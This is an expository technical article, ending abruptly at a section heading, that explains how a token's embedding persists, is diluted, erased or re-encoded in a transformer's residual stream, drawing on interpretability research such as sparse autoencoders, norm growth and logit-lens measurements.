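# Persistence of token-embedding directions in the residual stream across layers

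## What does it mean for a token's embedding to persist in the residual stream?

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each position in the sequence, it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer then adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

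Whether the embedding persists in that total depends on what "persists" means. In one sense, it persists at every layer of every standard model, because it is always one of the terms being added. In the senses that matter for interpreting a model, persistence is an empirical question, and the answer can differ from one sense to another.

### From token to prediction

The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one row for each item in the model's vocabulary. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, distinguish vocabulary items, which are unique, from tokens, which are their occurrences in a text. Every occurrence of "bank" therefore starts from the same vector, whether the sentence is about money or rivers. As Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIDE*, a standard model uses the token's index only to look up this row, and works from vectors afterwards.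 A token's embedding direction is the unit vector along its row.

Each layer then applies two blocks. For each position, the attention block computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors. It is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The MLP block (some papers write "feed-forward network", or FFN) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. A block's component output is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and a state is the value of the stream at one position after one layer.

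A block first normalises its input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 uses a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that early transformers normalised the output of each block, while modern ones consistently normalise the input, which is called pre-norm. The additive arithmetic of the residual stream depends on this placement.

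After the last layer, the model normalises the final state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for every vocabulary item. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### The residual stream as a sum

Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $x_\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$ at a position that holds this token, so that $x_0 = e_t$. Each layer of a pre-norm transformer makes two additions:

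$$\tilde{x}_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell, \qquad a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{\ell-1}))$$

$$x_\ell = \tilde{x}_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde{x}_\ell))$$

(The attention block also takes in the normalised states of earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) Substituting each line into the next, from the first layer upwards, gives

$$x_\ell = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

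*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. This sum is exact apart from rounding. The blocks and the normalisation are nonlinear, but they act on a copy of the stream, and the model adds their output to the stream without rescaling either. If the model normalised after the addition instead, each step would rescale everything accumulated so far, including the embedding, by an amount that varies with the input.

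The residual stream is still a sum under some variations in architecture. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for architectures in which a block's update includes its own normalisation. In that case, the component output in the sum is the normalised vector. GPT-2 adds a position vector at the input, which contributes one more fixed term.

A few recent models replace the plain sum with a weighted one. The team behind the Kimi models introduced this design, called Attention Residuals, and *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the formula. Each block takes as input a mixture of earlier outputs, with softmax weights instead of fixed coefficients of one. The embedding is one of the sources in the mixture, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), so its weight can fall close to zero at one block and rise again at a later one. The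 technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large model that uses a version of this scheme and computes the weights separately for each token.

Exactness also reveals little about how much the embedding matters. All the other terms are functions of $e_t$, so the token influences a state through them as well as through the first term. The state's norm also grows with depth, so any one contribution makes up a shrinking share of the state, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) observes of layer outputs.

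### The direct path, and tied embeddings

Because the unembedding is linear, the logits split up in the same way as the state. Ferrando and colleagues write them as the sum of one contribution from each component and $e_t W_U$ from the embedding. They leave out the final normalisation, which for any given state acts as a fixed scaling and shift. The direct path is the route by which the embedding reaches the output, or any later layer, through the skip connections alone.

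The term $e_t W_U$ depends only on the current token, so it can only adjust the odds of each next token given that one. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it often handles pairs that general grammar does not predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". They therefore would not expect $W_U$ to be the inverse of $W_E$, despite the name "unembedding", because a useful direct path maps a token to its likely successors rather than back to itself.

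Many models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2, nevertheless use a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, a design known as tied embeddings. Llama-3.1-8B keeps two matrices, and *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) reports that tying is uncommon above 70 billion parameters. Under tying, the direct path gives vocabulary item $v$ the score $e_t \cdot e_v$. This product is symmetric, so before the final normalisation the path gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". A token's score for itself is the squared length of its own embedding, which is the largest score if embeddings have similar lengths. The direct path of a tied model by itself therefore favours repeating the current token, and the component outputs have to counter this.

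Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices also makes persistence harder to measure. In a tied model, a state that points along the row for "chord" may carry a trace of the input token "chord" or a prediction that "chord" comes next, and we can't tell which from the direction alone. Untied models can keep separate directions for the two.

### Sparse autoencoders

States are hard to interpret directly. A model seems to represent many more properties of text than its states have dimensions, so it cannot give each property an axis of its own, a condition that researchers call superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to undo it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds each state by way of a longer vector, most of whose entries are zero. In the notation of Liu and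 Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, an SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(x W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = z W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one latent, which many papers call a "feature". Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the latent's encoder direction. The dot product of the state with this direction, plus a bias, determines how strongly the latent activates, and $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, the vector that the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, which have 16,384 latents for each layer, while the model's states have 2,304 dimensions.

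Cunningham and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimise $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activation, which pushes the autoencoder to account for each state with a few latents. They used one matrix for encoding and decoding, so each latent's encoder and decoder directions were the same. Liu and Deng instead allow the two directions to differ, so "the direction of a latent" is ambiguous unless one specifies which is meant. An SAE is a description that an analyst fits to the language model's states afterwards, not a part of the model itself.

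Cunningham and colleagues found latents that activate only on apostrophes, only on full stops, or only on the token "the". A latent is lexical if one token, or a few spelling variants of it, explains its activation regardless of context. Cho and colleagues call such latents single-token features and detect them from their activations or their decoder directions. The condition about context excludes one of the apostrophe latents, which activates only on apostrophes but misses many of them because other latents cover those in "I'll" and "don't".

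### Four meanings of persistence

Someone who says that a token's embedding persists at layer $\ell$ could mean any of the following:

1. The embedding is a term in the sum.
2. The state has a large component along the embedding direction.
3. Some method can decode the token from the state.
4. Later layers use the information about which token it was.

In a standard pre-norm transformer, the claim about the sum is true by construction. The claims about direction, decodability and use depend on the trained model, and a two-dimensional example shows that each can fail while the embedding stays in the sum. Let token A have the embedding (1, 0) and token B the embedding (−1, 0). Suppose the blocks up to some layer add the following vectors.

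| Case | Added to A | State for A | Added to B | State for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Collision | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Unread axis | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

In the quarter turn, the component outputs rotate each embedding by 90 degrees. Both states are then at right angles to both embeddings, so any measure of alignment with the embedding direction is zero. No information is lost, because the sign of the vertical coordinate identifies the token with certainty, and a later block can read that coordinate as easily as it could have read the horizontal one. An SAE trained on these states could contain a perfect lexical latent for A whose encoder and decoder directions are orthogonal to A's embedding.

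Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. This rotates the embeddings too, so the angle between embedding and state stays the same. But the quarter turn happens between layers and changes that angle. A block can produce it by adding the rotated vector minus the original.

This gap limits a control experiment in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* by Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026). In six models, they found that from the first layer they measured, a state is closer to the final state at its own position than to the average final state from other contexts. To check whether the input token explained this, they removed each state's component along the input token's embedding direction. Early states were still closer to their own final state in all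 six models when closeness was measured by cosine. They take this as support for a contribution from the wider context, but they allow that token identity may be encoded in other directions. If the model had already rotated the token's information to a direction orthogonal to its embedding, removing the embedding component would leave that information intact.

A and B occurred in different contexts, and the component outputs happened to bring both states to (3, 1), so no method can recover the token from that state. A's state still has a cosine of about 0.95 with A's embedding direction, because the blocks added a good deal along that direction. So a large component along the embedding direction need not come from the embedding or identify the token.

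Exact collisions hardly ever arise in practice. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under standard random initialisation and training, two different prompts give the same final state at their last position with probability zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the input from the states of one layer by moving along the sequence and, at each position, trying vocabulary items until one reproduces the observed state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that for GPT-2, recovery has a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Anyone with a copy of the model and precise enough states can therefore decode the token at practically any depth, so it means very little to say that some method can do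 this. It is more informative to say which method can, such as a linear classifier or a search for the nearest embedding.

A token can be recoverable from the residual stream by exhaustive search and still be of little use to the next block, because the states for two different tokens can be nearly identical. Jaiswal and colleagues fed a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model pairs of sentences that differed in a single token, such as "1847" and "1851", or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". The distance between the paired states stayed near zero through most of the layers, although each state contained its own token's embedding. They also proved that if two states are a distance $\delta$ apart and the task requires outputs a distance $C$ apart, an MLP block that can stretch distances by a factor of at most $L$ has an error of at least $(C - L\delta)/2$ on at least one of the two.

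Jaiswal and colleagues also say that once intermediate layers erase a distinction, it is lost to all later layers. Their measurements suggest that the intermediate layers reduce distinctions without fully erasing them. The distances increase again in the last few layers, though less for numbers, which could not happen if no difference had survived until then. These distances are also absolute, so growth in the states' norm would tend to inflate them at depth.

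The unread axis shows that a token can be decodable without being used. Both states are at 45 degrees to their embeddings, and the token can be decoded from each. Suppose, however, that all later blocks and the unembedding ignore the horizontal coordinate. Replacing A's state with B's then changes nothing downstream. Only an intervention can reveal this lack of effect. Cunningham and colleagues removed one apostrophe latent from the stream and found that the logit for a following "s" fell more than any other, which is evidence that the model uses that signal. Liu and Deng set a single latent's activation to zero, which subtracts its decoder direction, scaled by its activation, from the state and leaves every other component unchanged.

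In a pre-norm model, deleting a direction can affect later blocks even if none of them reads it. Removing the horizontal coordinate from (1, 1) shortens the state from $\sqrt{2}$ to 1, so RMSNorm enlarges the vertical coordinate by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and later blocks respond to that change. Swapping in B's value instead keeps the length fixed and correctly shows no effect.

### Why the distinctions matter

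A latent deep in a network may only track which token is present, though researchers often interpret it as a concept. For example, a latent that seems to represent reconsidering an answer may respond mainly to the word "wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents from several models, mostly in middle-to-late layers. In each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary text, and inserted into unrelated passages a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the latents then activated significantly more. Some of these increases were small by the usual convention, but in the 14 configurations of the main results, 23 to 66 of every 100 latents showed a large increase.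 The researchers then had a language model construct counterexamples for 248 of the latents that had not responded to the insertions, and judged none of them a genuine reasoning latent.

The experiment does not show how the token signal reached those layers. It may have persisted in the residual stream from the embedding, or an earlier block may have recomputed it in a different direction. Because Ma and colleagues scored each latent by its highest activation anywhere in a passage, some latents may also have responded at a position near the inserted token, where the residual stream started from a different token's embedding.

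## What happens to the embedding term as layers add their outputs?

The token embedding remains a term in the residual stream at every layer, but the direction of the residual state can move away from the embedding direction as blocks add their outputs. The angle between the two depends on how much the blocks add along the embedding direction and on the norm of the resulting state.

### The cosine between state and embedding

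Number the component outputs in the order in which the model adds them, attention and MLP alike, and call them $c_1, c_2, \dots$ Two of them come from each layer, so $x_\ell = e + c_1 + \dots + c_{2\ell}$. Let $\hat{e} = e/\|e\|$ be the embedding direction and let $p_k = c_k \cdot \hat{e}$ be the projection of the $k$-th output on it. Taking the dot product of $x_\ell$ with $\hat{e}$ and dividing by the length of the state gives

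$$\cos(x_\ell, e) = \frac{\|e\| + \sum_{k=1}^{2\ell} p_k}{\|x_\ell\|}.$$

An output at right angles to the embedding leaves the cosine's numerator unchanged but generally makes the state longer, so the cosine falls (dilution). An output with a negative $p_k$ cancels part of the embedding (erasure), and one with a positive $p_k$ adds to it (rewriting). An output can have a negative projection by accident, even if the block has not read the token, and it takes an intervention to distinguish this from a response to the token.

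### A worked example

Suppose the embedding and 99 block outputs, roughly the number produced by a model of about 50 layers, each have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Their sum has a squared length of 100, of which the embedding contributes 1%. The sum's length is therefore 10, and its cosine with the embedding is 0.1.

We can try to identify the token by comparing this state with every row of the embedding matrix. As an example, we use the dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, whose states have 2,304 entries and whose vocabulary has about 256,000 items, and assume for now that the other rows point in random directions. The cosine of the state with a random direction has mean zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021. The largest of 256,000 such cosines is typically between 0.09 and 0.10, which is only slightly below the true token's cosine.

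Mudarisov and colleagues make this more precise with an approximation they use to count how many final states lie closer to a given state than its own final state does. Among $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected number with a cosine above $a$ is about $N(1 - \Phi(a\sqrt{d}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a cosine of 0.1 this comes to 0.2, so the search would return the right token about four times in five. The table gives variations of this example.

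| Case | Length along the embedding | Length of the state | Cosine | Random rows expected to score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal outputs only | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| More orthogonal outputs | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | about 2,100 |
| One further block writes +1 along the embedding | 2 | 10.1 | 0.20 | practically none |
| One further block writes −1 along the embedding | 0 | 9.9 | 0 | about 128,000 |

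Doubling the length of the state lowers the token's rank from probably first to around two-thousandth. A single output of length 1, out of a hundred, can make the token unmistakable if it points along the embedding direction, or remove it from this measure completely if it points the opposite way. If one block writes +1 along that direction and a later one writes −1, the cosine returns to 0.1 and the final state looks exactly as if neither had happened.

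Real token embeddings are not random directions. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosines between pairs of token embeddings in dozens of models and took the mean plus two standard deviations as a rough upper limit for unrelated tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, this limit is 0.35, compared with 0.04 for random directions. Llama 3.1 8B is much closer to random, with a limit of 0.055 compared with 0.031.

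Some of this overlap is between related tokens. Guha found that variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" cluster together, and Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) report in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that the nearest neighbours of "2018" in GPT-2 medium are other years. If a variant has a cosine of 0.8 with the true token, then in the first case of the table it starts with a score of 0.08 instead of zero. It overtakes the true token about one time in eighteen, compared with less than one time in a million for a random row.

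In many models, the token embeddings share a direction, so their average pairwise cosine is well above zero. A block that writes along this direction raises the residual state's cosine with nearly every token embedding. A cosine of 0.2 with the input token's embedding therefore means little unless it is compared with the cosines for other tokens.

### How fast the norm grows

Adding an output $c$ to a state $x$ changes the squared norm by $2\,x \cdot c + \|c\|^2$. The state gets shorter only if $c$ opposes $x$ strongly enough for the first term to outweigh the second. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) calls this a geometric bias toward growth. If the outputs are independent and of equal length, the norm grows as the square root of their number, as in the example above. So after $L$ outputs of length 1, a block needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to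 overwrite the state, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out.

The early measurements showed faster growth than that. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, ran a range of prompts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and found that the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold over those 36 layers. The outputs of the attention and MLP blocks grew at roughly the same rate as the stream, although the attention outputs fell behind from about layer 30. In most other models they tried, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, but in some EleutherAI models it fell in the last two layers.

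Later work has found that the norm of the residual stream grows in newer models too, at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, each over the range of layers it analysed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B the norm rose rapidly while the component outputs grew more slowly. The size of the outputs relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers.

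Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that the residual stream's norm at the first position in a sequence spikes by a factor of 310 at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. Any average over positions that includes the first will misstate what happens to ordinary tokens, and Heimersheim and Turner left it out of theirs.

Growth in the norm dilutes the embedding only if the new material points in a different direction, so these factors alone don't measure dilution. If a block adds a multiple $\beta x$ of the current state $x$, both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine grow by a factor of $1 + \beta$, and the cosine stays the same. A fivefold growth in the norm could therefore cut the cosine to a fifth or leave it unchanged.

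GPT2-XL seems to lie between these extremes. Heimersheim and Turner calculated how fast the norm would grow if each output were uncorrelated with the existing stream, and the norm they observed grew much faster. The outputs must therefore, on balance, have pointed partly along the existing state. This doesn't tell us the sign of $p_k$, because the state contains much more than the embedding.

Gahtan and colleagues also found that the worked example's orthogonal outputs are an idealisation. They compared states across the layers of sixteen models by measuring how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. In fifteen of the models, the states were more similar than a simple formula predicts for layers whose contributions are unrelated. The persistent initial state did not explain the excess similarity, but correlations between the layers' outputs largely did. Because the measure ignores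 rotations, two layers can write the same information in perpendicular directions and still count as similar. The correlation is therefore evidence that layers repeat information, not that they repeatedly write along $\hat{e}$.

Some recent designs limit the norm directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of outputs accumulated so far. This scales every term in the stream equally, so for given component outputs, the cosine between the embedding and the stream is the same as in a plain sum. Later outputs can therefore still dilute the embedding even when the norm is stable.

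### What a later block reads

Because each block normalises its input, it never receives the embedding at full strength once the state has grown. RMSNorm divides the state by $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ before it applies its learned scale. The length of the normalised state along the embedding direction is therefore

$$\sqrt{d}\,\cos(x, e).$$

In 2,304 dimensions, the embedding has a length of 48 in the normalised input to the first attention block. In the normalised state from the worked example, its length is 4.8, although its length in the residual stream has not changed. For comparison, the normalised state typically has a component of length 1 along a random direction.

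A later block can make up for this with larger weights. If its weights along $\hat{e}$ are ten times as large, it responds to the embedding as strongly as the first block did. But it also responds ten times as strongly to anything else along $\hat{e}$, so larger weights cannot improve the signal-to-interference ratio.

Normalisation also makes precise erasure difficult. To delete a vector $v$ from the stream, a block has to write exactly $-v$, but its input is the rescaled state, which does not preserve the length of $v$. Heimersheim and Turner's favoured guess is that the norm grows exponentially for this reason, because it may be hard to cancel old features and easy to overshadow them by making new ones 4.5% larger. If they are right, dilution would be the usual way a transformer clears out old information, while a few circuits amplify whatever has to last.

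The growth seems to be built into the weights. The attention weights in GPT2-XL grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random normalised vectors to the MLP blocks, the outputs still grew exponentially between layers 30 and 43. Summarising this line of work, Ferrando and colleagues note that the matrices that write to the stream grow with depth, but those that read from it do not.

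### Components that write token identity

The first MLP block's output can also carry the token's identity. The block receives a state that is still mostly embedding, so its output can differ for every vocabulary item, much like a second embedding table added to the first. If the new vector for a token points partly along its embedding, $p_k$ is positive and the block rewrites the embedding in the sense defined above. If the new vector is orthogonal to the embedding, the block has re-encoded the token in a new direction. The state then contains more information about the token, even though its cosine with the embedding has gone down.

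In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and measured how the predictions changed. Changes to the middle layers made the predictions only slightly worse, but removing the first layer left them close to noise in every model. They conclude that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, moving the token from the embedding's coordinates into those of the residual stream.

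Deleting the first layer left the whole embedding term in the sum, but the later layers still could not use it. This suggests that they rely mainly on what the first layer computes from the token. The evidence is indirect, because the deletion also removes the first attention block and gives every later layer inputs unlike any it received in training. A more direct test would remove only the embedding term after the first layer has run, leaving that layer's output in place.

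Re-encoding can continue far beyond the first layer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions. Certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) attend to the label of the correct answer, such as "B", and raise the score of that letter. The researchers combined the unembedding with the matrices such a head uses to copy, and applied the result to the residual stream at the label at successive depths. The signal for the label's identity grew steadily. MLP blocks supplied nearly all of it, mostly after layer 15.

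If the signal came only from the original embedding, it would have stayed constant in this measurement. Its growth therefore shows that later blocks also write token identity. They don't necessarily write it along the embedding direction, because the measurement tracks whatever directions the heads read, and those directions differ partly from head to head.

Attention heads also bring in the identities of other tokens. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) works through a case with two heads. Leaving out position vectors and normalisation, let a position hold token $a$, and let the first head copy token $b$ from an earlier position by way of a matrix $M_1$. A second head, with matrix $M_2$, then copies from a position that holds $a'$ and has already received $b'$. The state becomes

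$$x = e_a + e_b M_1 + e_{a'} M_2 + e_{b'} M_1 M_2.$$

The sum now contains four token embeddings, and only the first is in its original form. Each head has moved what it copied into a separate subspace, where a third head can read it. The copies mostly dilute $e_a$, because they add length in other directions. If a head's matrix leaves embeddings nearly unchanged, the copy of $b$ lies along $e_b$, and the state points toward both $a$ and $b$. In that case, if $a$ and $b$ are the same word, the copy also lies along $e_a$, so an earlier occurrence of the word makes $p_k$ positive.

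Real models often move information between tokens in early layers. Lad and colleagues found that heads in these layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they identified one in Pythia 2.8B (head 5 of layer 2) that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. After such a step, the state at "ans" in "shenanigans" has to represent the whole word, and the identity of the "ans" token itself may matter little.

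### Components that erase

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components clear space in the residual stream by reading information and writing its negative, which they called memory management. They suspected this partly because so many neurons have to share the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw signs of memory management in the weights. Some MLP neurons had output weights nearly opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they detect. Some attention heads mostly attended to their own position and wrote back a negated copy.

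Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, caught such erasure in the act, in a model with four layers and 512 dimensions. They tracked the output $b$ of one attention head in the first layer with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which is 1 when the stream contains $b$ in full and 0 when nothing is left along it. Applied to an embedding, the ratio would be $1 + \sum p_k / \|e\|$. It is the cosine without its dilution: growth in the norm does not affect it, and any departure from 1 is due to writing along the vector in question.

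The ratio for the first-layer head stayed near 1 until the third attention block, then dropped to 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 91% of the first-layer head's output. To check that they were responding to this output, the researchers subtracted it from what the six heads copied but left it in the residual stream. The ratio after the block was then 0.91, so the six heads had been reading the output and writing its negative.

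This is strong evidence that erasure happens, but it comes from the output of one head in one small model, not from a token embedding. Repeating the experiment on embeddings would require only the ratio above and the same kind of subtraction.

Measurements on large models cover the whole residual stream, not the embedding term specifically. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it joined, in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative until around the middle of the network, where it switched sharply to positive. They interpret negative values as the layer erasing existing features and positive values as the layer strengthening them. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same switch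 from negative to positive in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It came between 56% and 75% of the way through the network in 35 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

The cosine compares a layer's output with the whole stream, which after a few layers consists largely of earlier outputs. It therefore doesn't show that these models erase their embeddings in the first half and restore them in the second. A layer could remove what the previous layer wrote without touching the embedding. Csordás and colleagues also caution that features in superposition may not fit this reading, and that the measure misses new features that a layer writes while erasing old ones. The projections $p_k$ on each token's own embedding would show whether the embedding is erased and restored, but these papers do not report them.

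### The direct path to the output

The unembedding is the last component to read the embedding, which reaches it along the direct path. A model with no layers would have only this path, and Elhage and colleagues note that the best it could do is reproduce bigram statistics, the log-probability of each next token given the current one.

The final state is also normalised, so the direct path from the embedding adds $\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|x_L\|}\, e_t W_U$ to the logits before the learned scale is applied. This contribution shrinks as $\|x_L\|$ grows, just as the embedding's contribution to each block's normalised input shrinks as the norm of the residual stream grows.

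In a model with tied embeddings, the logit of vocabulary item $v$ becomes

$$\sqrt{d}\,\|e_v\|\,\cos(x_L, e_v).$$

In a tied model, the current token's logit at the last layer is the cosine from the beginning of the section multiplied by a constant. The same quantity therefore measures how closely the state still aligns with the input embedding and how strongly the model predicts a repeat of the input token.

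In the worked example, with rows of length 1, a cosine of 0.1 in 2,304 dimensions gives the current token a logit of 4.8. The token would be about 120 times as probable as any token with a logit of zero, although its embedding makes up only 1% of the squared norm.

The network has to counteract this whenever the next token differs from the current one, but it can do so without erasing the embedding. If a block writes a vector of length 2 along the row of the correct next token, that token gets a logit of 9.4 and the current one falls to 4.7. Writing −1 along the current token's row would also remove its advantage. In their late layers, the models that Lad and colleagues examined have many suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens. GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding weights, so a neuron that suppresses the current token necessarily writes against that token's embedding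 direction. This doesn't establish how often such neurons suppress the current token rather than other unlikely ones. Lys and colleagues treat what remains of the input token as interference with prediction and look for ways to adjust the skip connections to reduce it.

In untied models, the direct path gives the current token almost no extra score. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average cosine between a token's input row and its output row was 0.012 in an untied version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B.

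In a tied model, the "embedding direction" is mostly a direction for predicting the token, because the shared matrix resembles an untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix. After fitting the best linear map between matrices, the tied OLMo-1B matrix had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied version's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. This appears to happen because the output side supplies most of the gradient early in training, since increasing the gradient from the input side reduced the bias toward the output matrix.

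Even in an untied model, the direct path's score can exaggerate what the embedding contributes. Researchers often use direct logit attribution, which multiplies a single component's output by the unembedding to estimate its effect on the prediction. Janiak and colleagues showed that this estimate can be misleading when later components erase that output. For prompts such as one about a cupboard that ends "either on the top or on the", the first-layer head they studied appeared to favour "bottom". Its apparent contribution did not change when they gave it unrelated text as input, so it could not have been responding to the cupboard. Across ordinary text, later heads cancelled about 61% of the head's apparent effect on the logits. Likewise, $e_t W_U$ may assign a large score to some next token while a later block writes the opposite, and this cancellation is not visible in the embedding's own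 term.

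## How deep in the network can the input token still be read?

How deep the input token can still be read depends on the method. Looking up the nearest token embedding fails for many tokens before the middle of the network, while a search that reruns the model on candidate tokens can succeed at any depth. Linear probes fall between the two, and their accuracy does not always decline with depth.

### The logit lens

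A common way to read an intermediate state is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It skips the remaining layers, multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix, and ranks the vocabulary items by score. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that intermediate states read this way already resemble next-token predictions. In a tied model, where the embedding and unembedding share weights, the ranking also shows whether a state still points toward the embedding of its input token.

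Lys and colleagues applied the lens to all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, which has tied embeddings. One example is a Wikipedia passage about the Fourier transform that contains the words "musical chord into the intensities of its". The table shows the lens's output at each of these tokens, where layer 0 is the embedding.

| Input token | Layers that decode to the input token | Typical result in the middle layers | Result in layers 21–26 |
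|---|---|---|---|
| musical | 0–20 | musical | instrument |
| chord | 0–9 | itself | into |
| into | some of 0–6 | lenker | its |
| the | 0–10 | various, code identifiers | various, frequency |
| intensities | some of 0–6 | itself | of |
| of | some of 0–6 | lenker | various, its, the |
| its | 0–9 | #### | constituent, component |

For most of the input tokens, the top decoded token becomes one unrelated to the passage, and plausible next words appear only from about layer 18. "Musical" is an exception and remains the top token until layer 20. The unrelated tokens follow a pattern, with both nouns decoding to "itself" for several layers and both prepositions to "lenker". This could happen if the middle layers wrote a vector for each word's grammatical role and those vectors happened to lie near the rows for "itself" and "lenker", but seven tokens are too few to support a conclusion.

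Lys and colleagues counted how often the lens's top five items included the input token or the next token across 1,000 sequences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The shift from the input token to the next token comes around layer 17, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They conclude that a substantial part of the forward pass remains tied to the input token.

That may overstate how long the token stays readable, because the shift only shows which of two match rates is higher. In the example, at six of the seven positions, the top item between layers 11 and 17 is neither the input token nor the next token.

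They also measured the cosine of each state with the embeddings of the input token and the next token, in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. All three models go from input-aligned to output-aligned, at different depths. A further measure places each state on the line from the input token's embedding $e_t$ to the next token's embedding $e_n$, with 0 at the input token and 1 at the next:

$$\frac{(x - e_t)\cdot(e_n - e_t)}{\|e_n - e_t\|^2}.$$

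If the two embeddings have the same length, a state at right angles to both of them gets a score of exactly ½. A score of ½ can therefore mean either that the state is halfway between the two tokens or that it is unrelated to both. Judging by the example, many states in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B are closer to being unrelated to both.

### Why a shared mean calls for centring

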